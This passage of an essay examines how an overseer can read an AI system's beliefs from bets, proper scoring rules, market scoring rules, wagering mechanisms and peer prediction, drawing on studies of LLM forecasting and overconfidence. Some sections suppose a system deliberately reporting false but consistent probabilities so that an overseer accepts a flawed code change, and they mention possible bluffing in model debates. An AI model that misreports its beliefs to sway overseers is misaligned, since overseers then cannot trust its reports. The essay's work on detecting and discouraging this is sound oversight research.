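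Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a violation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, violated the negation rule on more than half of the question pairs. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a newer model, GPT-5.1. When they ran it with web search on recent forecasting questions, its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 0.2 more or less than 1.

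Violations of some rules predict accuracy much better than violations of others. In Paleka and colleagues' comparison of forecasters, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The correlations for the negation rule were 0.60 and −0.36. One likely reason is that a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything satisfies the negation rule but would violate the conditional rule, which requires the probability of both events happening to be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An overseer with time for only a few questions should probably include conditional ones.

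A list of rules can also miss an inconsistency that the full calculation would find. Suppose A gives 0.4 to each of three claims, of which at most one can be true. Any two sum to 0.8, which is allowed, but all three sum to 1.2. An arbitrageur who sells A a ticket on each claim, paying 1 if that claim is true, collects 1.2 and pays out at most 1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) argues for building tests on de Finetti's theorem for this reason. The theorem holds in both directions, so a system that passes on a given set of answers would pass any other test of probabilistic consistency on those answers. The test can also be used on work that people cannot check, because nobody has to know which claims are true.

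A system that passes on one set of questions may still fail when more are added, because adding questions can raise the sure profit but never lower it. The number of outcomes to consider also grows quickly. With four possible ranges of returns on each of four days, there are already 256. Andrews also advises giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since it is unclear whether the answers it gives as an economist, for example, have to agree with those it gives as a biotechnology expert.

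Andrews describes a related test that uses purchases instead of stated probabilities. The overseer gives the system a budget and a menu of tickets that pay out in different outcomes, changes the prices several times, and records what the system buys. A theorem by Echenique and Saito gives the exact conditions under which one probability distribution and one risk-averse attitude to money could explain all the purchases. The test would suit a system that is going to bet, because it allows for caution as well as belief. Andrews found no study that had applied the test to language models.

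### When both sides expect to win

Two systems can each pass these tests and still give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) provides the clearest evidence. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 policy debates in each of four conditions, using ten models available in early 2025. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model gave its chance of winning as a "bet" from 0 to 100, which it was instructed to think of as dollars. These bets were closer to stated probabilities than to wagers at fixed odds.

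| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates that ended with both sides above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models, private bets | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model, private bets | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Two copies, each told its chance was exactly 50 percent | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Two copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Both sides of a single debate can reasonably put their chances of winning above 75 percent, although Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible. In the running example, A gives X a probability of 0.8 and B gives not-X a probability of 0.8, and both are reasoning correctly from different evidence. Over many debates, however, the stated chances of well-calibrated debaters must average 50 percent, even if each side knows things the other doesn't, because exactly one side wins each debate. The average of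 75.2 percent in debates between copies is therefore about 25 points too high.

A bookmaker could make a sure profit from two copies that each put their chance of winning at 75.2 percent, the closing average for copies with private bets. The bookmaker sells each copy a ticket for 0.752 that pays 1 if that copy wins, so it collects 1.504, pays out 1 and keeps 0.504. At a price of 0.70, each copy would expect to gain 0.052 by buying, and the bookmaker would still keep 0.40. Each copy would also expect to gain from betting against the other at even odds.

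Each copy could be consistent on its own, because each could put its chance of losing at 24.8 percent. The problem appears only when someone adds up the answers from both sides. Before A and B bet, the overseer could therefore swap their positions and check whether the system that was confident of winning from one side is just as confident from the other.

Making the bets public had little effect. The opening averages for copies, 64.1 with private bets and 63.5 with public ones, were statistically indistinguishable, and the closing averages were just as close. By the agreement theorem, rational copies with a common prior should have moved towards each other once they could see each other's bets. However, they did not have quite the same information at the end, since each had just written a closing speech that the other had not read. Prasad and Nguyen suspect that some models were bluffing.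 When bets were public and a model's private reasoning contained a number, the bet differed from that number 20.4 percent of the time. But the rate was 17.6 percent when copies bet privately, so the evidence for bluffing is weak.

The opening bets also seem to have taken little account of the opponent. In another variant, Prasad and Nguyen told the models that they faced a highly skilled debater, though the opponent was really a copy. The average opening bet was 63.9, almost the same as when the prompt described the opponent as equally capable. A prompt that asked models to consider why the opponent might win was better at limiting the later rise in confidence, which it cut to about 3 points.

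No one seems to have directly repeated these debates with the models of 2026, but newer studies have found the same tendency in other settings. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its chance of completing a task, and that several leading models became more overconfident as a long task went on. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents judged their success less accurately after finishing than before starting. The size of the error varies a lot between models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 was too optimistic by 13 points on one benchmark, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

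*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) is closer to the original design, because copies of one model discussed questions with known answers. On hard arithmetic problems, a Ministral model's stated confidence averaged 98 percent, but it was right 14 percent of the time. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was also smaller after discussion than when each copy corrected itself alone. If that holds for bets, an overseer should collect them before the systems discuss the question.

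Part of the cause may be that models are more confident in their own statements. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's, by 16 to 27 points depending on the form of the question. If A has reported a flaw and B has reported clean code, this bias alone could make both willing to bet. The overseer can reduce it by presenting each report as someone else's before asking for odds.

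### Whether the copies really disagree

Two copies of a model that bet on opposite sides of a debate have the same training and have read nearly the same text. In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg argues that they do not disagree in Aumann's sense. Aumann's theorem is about agents who hold beliefs about the world and update them on private evidence. A language model has a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, and two copies with the same prompt can give different answers because of random sampling. Konigsberg calls this pseudo-disagreement. He extends the term to different models, whose answers diverge because training has given them different ways of turning a prompt into text. On his view, the divergence gives an observer information about the models but not about the claim.

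The argument is convincing for two samples of a short answer from one model. If A answers 0.8 on one run and 0.2 on the next, a bet between the two runs is a bet on a random draw. The argument also fits the debates well, since the only important difference between the copies was the side the experimenters had assigned them. An overseer can test for this kind of randomness by asking each system the same question many times. If A's answers vary from run to run as much as they differ from B's, a bet between A and B is weak evidence that their beliefs differ.

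Konigsberg's wider conclusion is less convincing. He compares a model's internal representations of truth to a thermometer, which tracks temperature without believing anything. But a thermometer reading is still evidence about the temperature. In the running example, A's "flaw" has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the overseer should raise the probability of X whether or not A has beliefs. Each model's reasoning can also count as a private signal, even if both models have read the same code.

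Models may also have beliefs in the sense that betting requires, since Smolin and Wilder's single hidden number predicted the most capable models' responses well. Konigsberg could reply that a number which predicts behaviour isn't a belief that the model revises over time. But such a number is probably enough for an overseer who wants to read odds. Konigsberg's argument still shows that we can't assume the agreement theorem applies to language models without first establishing that their odds are stable and respond to evidence.

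### Consistent answers can still be wrong or dishonest

Probabilities can be consistent and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent tomorrow is perfectly consistent. Dragonevskiy trained a small model to avoid Dutch books, and in half of the runs it became consistent but lost accuracy. Some of these runs ended with every probability near 0.5, and others with extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy on claims with known answers largely fixed this. An untrained model with 7 billion parameters also scored close to zero on Dragonevskiy's main measure of inconsistency, though it was almost certain of nearly everything.

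Making forecasts consistent doesn't reliably make them more accurate either. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent. In this example from Yuan and colleagues, the nearest consistent forecast is 0.45 for both. That lowers the total squared error of the two forecasts however the election turns out. But if the candidate loses, raising the first forecast from 0.40 to 0.45 has made it less accurate, and the overseer may care only about that forecast. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts, it removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4 percent worse. A model they trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast improved the score by 9 percent. Paleka and colleagues had earlier corrected forecasts by arbitrage and found no reliable gain in accuracy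 or in consistency on other rules.

Consistency does not show that a system is sincere either. Suppose A's analysis has returned "flaw", so its real probability for X is 0.8, but A wants the overseer to accept the change. A can answer every question as if the result had been "clean". It would then give 0.2 for X and 0.8 for not-X. If the audit finds two in three flaws, A would give 0.13 for the claim that there is a flaw and the audit finds it. No arbitrageur could make a sure profit from these numbers. An honest but careless system that gave 0.8 for X and 0.3 for not-X would do worse on the test, because its probabilities add up to more than 1.

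## Setting stakes so that a bet shows a probability

A stake is meant to discourage that kind of false answer by making A expect to lose from it. Suppose A thinks a flaw is 80 percent likely but says 0.2. If the overseer holds it to that price, A has to sell tickets for 0.2 that each pay 1 if the flaw exists, so it expects to lose 0.6 on each. This deters A only if it minds losing what it stakes. Even then, its odds will also depend on how much it minds and on what else it could gain or lose from the audit.

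### What the system is betting with

The easiest stake to set up is points that exist only in the prompt. The overseer can give A a budget of points that carries over, so that a loss today limits tomorrow's bets. Or A's developer can train A with its winnings as the reward. This makes the behaviour that won the bets more likely in future, whether or not A wants points in any ordinary sense.

Promises of money don't reliably make models try harder. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 PhD-level science questions to five models, 25 times each. Offering a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars had no meaningful overall effect on accuracy. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, by Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), models reported more motivation for a task when promised $1,000 for it, and chose it more often over an alternative, but such encouragement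 had mixed effects on their performance. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025.

A bet doesn't require the system to make extra effort, though, only that its choices respond to the payoffs as they would if it valued the points. Smolin and Wilder tested something close to this by also presenting each bet in two other forms, as a probability above which to act and as penalties for missed cases and false alarms. GPT-5.6 Terra began to act at close to the intended probability in all three forms, while weaker models strayed further from it. So imaginary points can serve as stakes for a strong model that is following instructions. An overseer could run the same comparison on A to estimate how much the betting format itself shifts A's choices.

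This is weaker evidence about a model with aims of its own. Yamin and colleagues think it is hard to justify assuming any particular preferences for a language model, or to give one credible incentives in a simulation. If A wants the overseer to accept the change, it may give up any number of imaginary points to get that.

A budget that carries over from bet to bet gives losses a consequence, but the system then has to manage it. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a bankroll to bet on a simulated season of English football and rewarded growth in the bankroll's logarithm. Nearly every model discussed the standard formula for sizing bets. But in 9 of the 25 runs the model used no principled rule when it bet, and in 7 it wrote code for the formula and never ran it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version, failed to call it, and accidentally staked 98 percent of its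 remaining money on one match, which an observer could easily have mistaken for near certainty.

### What the size of a stake shows

The formula those models discussed dates from 1956 and is known as the Kelly criterion. Suppose A stakes a fraction f of its wealth on X at a price of q per ticket. For each unit of wealth it gets f/q tickets, so its wealth is multiplied by 1 − f + f/q if X is true and by 1 − f if X is false. If A believes X with probability p and wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, it chooses f to maximise

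p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The derivative is zero at f = (p − q)/(1 − q), which is the right stake whenever p is above q. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, A stakes 0.6 of its wealth. An overseer who knows that A follows this rule can calculate A's belief from its stake.

But if A is more cautious and stakes only half as much, 0.3 of its wealth, the same calculation gives a belief of 0.65. In general, a bettor who stakes a fraction k of the Kelly amount appears to believe q + k(p − q), so more caution moves the apparent belief closer to the price. For example, the trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probability is only an estimate. If A did the same, it would appear to believe 0.575.

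A second bet at a different price can separate A's caution from its belief if the caution is constant. Suppose A stakes 0.3 of its wealth at a price of 0.5 and about 0.214 at a price of 0.65. Multiplying each stake by 1 − q, where q is the price, gives 0.15 and 0.075. These must equal k(p − 0.5) and k(p − 0.65), where p is A's probability and k reflects its caution. The only solution is p = 0.8 and k = 0.5. The overseer should choose the prices at random and tell A so, or A might treat the price as evidence about the code.

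It is unclear how many models are steady enough for this. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models' stakes on football matches with their stated confidence. The correlation was 0.85 for Grok, a little over 0.5 for Gemini and ChatGPT, and −0.20 for Claude, which staked more on outsiders that it thought the market had underrated. This can be sensible, because stakes should depend on the gap between belief and price. By the Kelly formula, a bettor who gives an outcome a probability of 0.4 should stake 25 percent of its wealth at a price of 0.2, while one who gives it 0.9 should stake only about 17 percent at 0.88. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with that gap. Claude's bets on outsiders tended to lose, but an overseer who took its larger stakes as a sign of greater confidence would have got its beliefs backwards.

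The most encouraging evidence comes from a pilot with invented coins. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six others would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In the control condition they only answered yes or no. In the betting condition each started with a million coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 of them on every prediction, at even odds. Each condition had 5,400 predictions. Larger bets were much more often right:

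| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 and up | 170 | 98.8% |

The stakes clearly carried information, but the table probably overstates how much. Over four rounds, the models' average bankroll grew from 1 million to 6.7 million coins, and their accuracy rose from 75 to 87 percent. Some of the large bets may therefore have been right only because they came in later rounds. Small bets also did not always mean doubt. In one run, Qwen 3 Max staked a single coin on every first-round prediction, and 70 percent were correct.

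Betting did not clearly make the models more accurate. They were right 81.5 percent of the time when they bet and 79.1 percent when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant with nine runs per condition (p = 0.089). A forecaster who always said yes for the four strongest models and no for the two weakest would have been right 86 percent of the time. Todasco acknowledges having done little to convince the models that the coins mattered. Todasco also never asked for a probability in the control condition, so the pilot can't show whether a stake reveals more than a direct question would.

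### When points are worth more if the claim is true

Caution always pulls the apparent belief towards the price, but a side interest can push it in either direction. Suppose A will have 90 points if the audit finds nothing, but a penalty will leave it with 30 if the audit finds a flaw. If A values points logarithmically, an extra point is worth three times as much to it if the audit finds a flaw.

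Let v₁ be the value of a point when X is true and v₀ its value when X is false. A small ticket bought at price q gains 1 − q points in the first case and loses q in the second. A stops buying when the two balance:

p × v₁ × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × v₀ × q.

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(v₁/v₀).

The log-odds of the price equal the log-odds of the belief plus the logarithm of the value ratio. A ratio of 3 adds about 1.10, so if A believes X with probability 0.5, it will trade as if its probability were 0.75, and if it believes X with probability 0.8, it will trade as if it were 0.92.

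More tickets on X will not help the overseer find the true belief. Three bettors would accept the same small bets at a price of 0.75: one who believes X with probability 0.75 and has no side interest, one with a belief of 0.5 for whom money is worth three times as much if X is true, and one with a belief of 0.9 for whom it is worth a third as much if X is true. Economists call preferences like these state-dependent utility. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) showed that an expert's outside interests also distort other ways of measuring probability, including lotteries and scoring rules. The economist Edi Karni and others have studied the general problem. If money can be worth different amounts in different states of the world, one can change a person's probabilities, rescale the value of money in each state to compensate, and predict exactly the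 same choices. Choices therefore cannot identify the probabilities without a further assumption.

Yamin and colleagues face a similar problem when a model's preferences vary with the evidence it sees. They count as belief whatever part of the model's decisions carries information about the truth. This seems reasonable if the overseer wants to know what A found in the code, but it does not remove a constant bias such as the one from the penalty.

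Overseers of AI systems can run two copies of A, one with a penalty if the audit finds a flaw and the other with the same penalty if it doesn't. Experimenters usually can't do this with human subjects. If the copies trade at 0.75 and 0.25, the average of the two log-odds is 0, which corresponds to a belief of 0.5. This works only if both copies believe what the overseer tells them about the penalties, and if A has no other interest in the result.

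The problem is worst when money is worth nothing if the claim is true. The value ratio is then 0, and nobody should pay anything for a ticket that pays out if the world ends, however likely they think that is. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, tried to avoid this problem with a bet that paid the pessimist first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

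Yudkowsky is paid in advance so that he can use his winnings while they still have value, but this also makes the bet a loan. If we ignore interest, the terms break even for someone who puts the chance of doom at 50 percent. If the lender could have earned 2 percent a year above inflation over the 13 years, the break-even probability falls to about 35 percent. At 5.5 percent it falls to roughly zero, and Caplan described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. One of his readers pointed out that Yudkowsky might also fail to repay.

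Yudkowsky wrote under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had just lost two large bets, while Caplan had won all of his, so he half-jokingly wanted Caplan's winning streak on the side of human survival. The odds are therefore weak evidence of what either man believed. Advance payment might still help reveal what A believes, if A expects the overseer to retire it should the audit find a flaw. But A would need to be able to use the points before the audit and still have enough afterwards to repay them.

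### Paying for the forecast itself

Instead of offering a ticket at one price, the overseer can pay A according to how accurate its stated probability turns out to be. The payment follows a proper scoring rule if A gets the highest payment on average by reporting what it really believes. The Brier score used earlier to measure accuracy is an example, with the score as a penalty. If A believes p and reports r, its expected penalty is

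p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report, so A minimizes its expected penalty by setting r equal to p. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives this proof for a benchmark that scores AI forecasters in this way. If A believes 0.8, its expected penalty is 0.16 when it reports 0.8, 0.25 when it reports 0.5, and 0.52 when it reports 0.2.

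A scoring rule is a large set of bets. Suppose A's report of r commits it to buying a tiny ticket at every price from 0 up to r. A expects to gain on tickets priced below its belief p and lose on those priced above it, so its best report is r = p. The total gain or loss on these tickets is the Brier score, apart from a scaling factor and a term that A's report cannot change. Accepting a single ticket at 0.5 would have shown only that A's belief was above 0.5.

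Another proper rule pays A the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

These proofs assume that A wants as many points as possible on average. A system that dislikes risk will usually report a probability closer to 0.5 than the one it believes, because its score then varies less. The overseer can correct for this by letting the score determine A's chance of winning one fixed prize. If that chance is 1 minus the Brier penalty, A maximises it by reporting honestly. A's attitude to risk doesn't matter because there are only two outcomes, winning the prize or not.

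Neither method removes a side interest. If the prize or the points are worth three times as much to A when there is a flaw, A will still report 0.75 when it believes 0.5, because it weights the two outcomes as before.

### A market that pays for information

The economist Robin Hanson turned the logarithmic rule into a market, the logarithmic market scoring rule. An operator offers to sell tickets on X and on not-X to anyone at any time, at prices set by a formula. If traders have so far bought x tickets on X and y on not-X, they have paid in total the change since the start in the cost function

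C(x, y) = b ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)),

where b is a number the operator chooses. The current price of a ticket on X is e^(x/b)/(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)). It starts at 0.5 and rises as traders buy.

Suppose b = 100 and A, who believes 0.8, is the first to trade. To move the price to 0.8 it has to buy 138.6 tickets, which cost 91.6 points. If there is a flaw, the tickets pay 138.6 and A gains 47.0, which is 100 × ln(0.8/0.5). If there is no flaw, A loses the 91.6 points, and 100 × ln(0.2/0.5) is −91.6. So A's reward is the improvement in the logarithmic score, multiplied by b. On average A expects

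0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3 points.

A would earn about 16.7 in expectation by stopping at 0.7 and about 14.8 by going on to 0.9, so it does best by moving the price to exactly the probability it believes.

The operator's loss is also limited. When several traders move the price in turn, their combined profit is b × ln(final price / starting price), where both prices are for the true outcome. The final price can't exceed 1, so with b = 100 and a starting price of 0.5, the operator loses at most 100 × ln 2, or 69.3 points, however many systems trade.

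This possible loss is a subsidy, and it gives A and B a reason to trade, which they lack under the no-trade theorem when they bet only with each other. In that bet, A could gain only what B lost, so B's willingness to sell was evidence that the ticket was worth less than A thought. The operator's willingness to sell is not evidence about the ticket's value, because under the formula it sells to everybody. Because the operator accepts an average loss in exchange for information, the systems' expected gains no longer have to sum to zero.

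In the original example, A's result is "flaw", B's is "clean", and both started at 0.5. A moves the price to 0.8. B infers A's result from this, combines it with its own, and arrives at 0.5. B then expects to gain 22.3 points by moving the price back to 0.5. Both trades were reasonable given what each system knew at the time. For this pair of results the operator loses nothing, because the price finishes where it began and one system's gain is the other's loss. Averaged over all the results the two analyses could return, the operator loses about 31.9 points. The final price of 0.5 reflects both systems' evidence, so the overseer should not treat it as the probability B would have given from its own result alone.

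Even with the subsidy, caution affects the price. Suppose A wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth and b = 100. If A has only 100 points, moving the price all the way to its own probability would put nearly everything it owns at risk, so it will stop at about 0.66. With 1,000 points, it would move the price to about 0.78. The operator therefore has to keep b small compared with the traders' budgets, but large enough that the reward for good information justifies the effort of finding it.

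### Letting each system choose its weight

In a wagering mechanism, each system reports a probability and stakes an amount on doing better than the others. An operator can then combine the forecasts, giving more weight to those with larger stakes. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) describes an older design in which a system receives its stake times the difference between its score and the whole group's stake-weighted average score.

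The size of a wager reveals very little to the overseer, because a system that expects to beat the average should stake as much as it can, and one that expects to fall short should stake nothing. The guarantee of honest forecasts also assumes that no system would revise its belief after seeing the others' reports, but systems that reason as in the no-trade theorem would.

Luo and colleagues change the payment to

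w × (own score − the others' score − c × w),

where w is the wager and c is a constant. If a system expects to outscore the others by a, it expects to earn wa − cw², which is highest at w = a/(2c). The wager is now proportional to the expected advantage. A's own report no longer affects the score it has to beat, so honesty is best whatever the others do. The operator may again lose money, but only up to a limit. With scores between 0 and 1 and c = 1, it is 0.25 points per question.

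Even so, the wager does not measure A's confidence, because it also depends on what A expects B to report. Suppose A's probability for the claim about the code is 0.8 and A uses the Brier score. If A expects B to report 0.2, it expects a penalty of 0.16 for itself and 0.52 for B. The advantage is 0.36, and with c = 1 A should wager 0.18. If A has the same belief but expects B to report 0.7, the advantage is only 0.01 and A should wager 0.005.

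However, expected advantage is more useful than confidence for combining forecasts. Luo and colleagues built a set of forecasting questions in which good evidence usually makes a model less certain, and gave the evidence to one of four copies of Gemma 2 9B. Weighting the copies equally gave an error of 25.6. Weighting them by confidence raised the error to 61.4, because the informed copy looked the least sure, while weighting them by their wagers lowered it to 2.2. A centralised method with access to every copy's internal activity did slightly better, at 1.3. With twelve copies, the wagers became less reliable and the error from weighting by them rose to about 13, compared with 1.8 for the centralised method.

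Each model's stakes in these wagers came from a small additional network, not from the model's own reasoning. The network read the model's internal activity and learned from past payouts how much to stake, while the model itself stayed fixed. The experiment therefore shows that a model's internal activity contains information about when it is likely to beat the others. It does not show whether a model would stake sensibly if the overseer asked it to.

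### Why profit is a poor measure of belief

The system that makes the most money does not necessarily have the most accurate beliefs, because profit also depends on the price, the stakes and luck. Suppose that changes like this one contain flaws 60 percent of the time, and A and B can both buy tickets at 0.5. Both believe the probability of a flaw is 0.8, so they are equally wrong. A stakes the full Kelly amount each time, which is 0.6 of its wealth, and B stakes half that fraction. In the long run, A loses about 8 percent of its wealth per bet, while B's wealth grows by about 1.5 percent per bet.

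An accurate forecaster will also make no money if the market is equally accurate, and will lose money if there are fees. Grady and colleagues' models bet at bookmakers' odds that included a margin of about 5.3 percent, and every model lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost an average of 7.9 percent. Its five runs over the same season ranged from a 34 percent gain to a 33 percent loss, so an observer could have learned little about its forecasting from one run. Results also depend on the market. In a trial that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe, six models traded real money for 57 days. All of them lost at least 16 percent on the prediction market Kalshi, but their losses on its rival Polymarket averaged only 1.1 percent.

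Nechepurenko and Shuvalov instead record each system's probability and compare its Brier score with that of the market price at the same moment. Stake sizes then don't affect the comparison, though luck still does. They calculate that it takes about 350 settled predictions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over the market, and roughly four times as many to detect an advantage of 0.01.

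## Settling bets on claims that are hard to check

The bets between A and B have relied on an audit to decide who won, but an overseer most needs help with claims that nobody can easily check. Bets on those claims can be settled in other ways, and each way changes what the odds mean, because a ticket's price reflects the chance of a payout.

### Waiting for the outcome

The overseer can wait for events to settle the claim. If attackers break in through the change, nobody will dispute that it had a flaw. The main drawback is delay, because the overseer has to accept or reject the change today, and A's developer cannot train A on winnings that arrive in two years. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the researchers settled the bets on the final prices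 instead.

Waiting also favours the side that says the flaw exists, since a break-in on any day can prove it right but no number of days without one can prove it wrong. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) describes a ticket for claims like "Bob is immortal". It pays 1 immediately, and the holder has to return the money if Bob dies. A ticket on "no flaw" could work the same way, but the holder might fail to repay, which is also a risk in Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan.

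Sometimes a forecast prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) gives the example of a company that asks forecasters whether a new electric car will sell. If their answers persuade the company not to build it, nobody finds out. Similarly, if A's warning leads the overseer to reject the change, no attacker will test it, so a system that warned about every change would never lose a bet.

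### Auditing a random share

An overseer that can audit only a few bets can choose them at random. Suppose it audits 5 percent of bets, multiplies the gains and losses on those by 20, and cancels the rest. If A's probability for X is 0.8, a ticket that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if X is true normally gives A an expected gain of 0.3. With random audits, A gains 10 with probability 0.05 × 0.8 and loses 10 with probability 0.05 × 0.2, so its expected gain is 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3 again. Random audits therefore don't change the incentives of a bettor that cares only about its average winnings.

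A cautious bettor will respond differently. If A follows the Kelly criterion, it would normally stake 0.6 of its wealth on this bet. With random audits, its stake matters only if an audit happens, and is then multiplied by 20, so A stakes 0.03 instead, which cancels out the multiplier. A still bets on the side it believes, but has only a twentieth of the usual incentive to study the code.

Caution can also distort a stated probability. Suppose the overseer deducts 20 times the Brier penalty from A's points in audited cases. If A thinks a claim has a 0.8 probability of being true, has 25 points and values them logarithmically, its best report is about 0.72. If an audit were guaranteed and the ordinary penalty applied, A would report 0.80.

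Limited funds have the opposite effect. Suppose A cares only about its average winnings but has only 5 points to lose. If it reports anything above 0.5 and the audit finds no flaw, it loses all 5, so it may as well report 1. If A believes the probability of a flaw is 0.8, it loses an average of 1 point in the audited cases by reporting 1, compared with 1.64 by honestly reporting 0.8.

Both problems shrink if A has a large budget and makes many small bets. With 1,000 reviews, the overseer will do about 50 audits, and much of the luck will average out. The systems must also be unable to predict which bets the overseer will audit. Random audits reduce the amount of checking, but they don't help with claims that nobody can check, no matter how much effort they put in.

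### Letting AI judges rule

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested AI judges on 1,189 questions that the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. For each question, three models received the same web sources and had to say whether the event had happened. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a third that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables.

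| Method | Correct rulings |
|---|---|
| Weakest single model | 81.2% |
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority vote of the three | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after reading each other's reasoning | 76.1% |

Extra judges added little, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Kota blames the poor result in the last row on confident models that talked others out of correct answers, but the paper's counts don't support this. Only 88 answers changed after the models read each other's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The gap between the discussion and voting conditions also seems to predate the discussion. Where all three models agreed from the start, the ruling was right 80.2 percent of the time in the discussion condition and 88.3 percent in the voting condition. The procedure up to that point was supposedly identical,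 so something else probably differed between the two runs.

Agreement between independent judges helped predict whether they were right. When all three agreed and their average confidence was high, which happened on 47 percent of the questions, they were right 97.9 percent of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8 percent of the time. An overseer could let the judges settle the first group of questions and send the rest to people.

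Stronger models were available in 2026 and would presumably make fewer mistakes. But people had already established the answers to Kota's questions. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 during a certain period. It did, but all three models ruled that it had not, because their sources contained only earlier forecasts. A judge of software might similarly treat the lack of a reported flaw as proof that there isn't one.

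The judge's mistakes affect the odds. Suppose the judge is right 83 percent of the time, whether or not there is a flaw. If A believes X with probability 0.8, it expects a ruling of "flaw" with probability 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.17, or about 0.70, so that is what a ticket is worth to it. An overseer who knows the error rate can work back from 0.70 to 0.8. This correction fails if A can tell which flaws the judge will miss, because A should then sell tickets on a claim even though it believes the claim. Settling bets by what a human judge comes to believe has the same weakness.

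### Paying systems for predicting each other

Without a judge, the overseer can still compare A's report with B's. The simplest scheme gives each system a point when their reports match. This works in the original example, where half of all changes have a flaw. If A's result is "flaw" and B reports honestly, B will report "flaw" 68 percent of the time, so A should report "flaw" too.

But real flaws are rarer. Suppose only 5 percent of changes have one, and each analysis is still right 80 percent of the time. Even when A's analysis finds a flaw, A expects B to report "clean" 70 percent of the time. To match B, A should therefore report "clean" despite its own result.

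Peer prediction corrects this by paying A for how much its report helps someone else to predict B's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version with three steps:

1. Another model, called the expert, gives the probability of B's report without seeing A's.
2. The expert reads A's report and gives the probability again.
3. A earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

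The systems then swap roles. In the example, B reports "flaw" for 23 percent of all changes. This rises to 30.4 percent when A's result is "flaw" and falls to 20.8 percent when it is "clean". If the expert knows these figures and the overseer multiplies the payments by 100, A earns:

| | B reports "flaw" | B reports "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| A reports "flaw" | 28.0 | −10.2 |
| A reports "clean" | −10.2 | 2.8 |

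If A's result is "flaw", A expects to gain 1.5 points by reporting "flaw" and lose 1.1 by reporting "clean". If its result is "clean", A expects to gain 0.1 by reporting "clean" and lose 2.2 by reporting "flaw". Honest reporting is now A's best choice in both cases, provided B is honest too. A "flaw" report that B confirms earns about ten times as many points as a confirmed "clean" report, because it was harder to predict.

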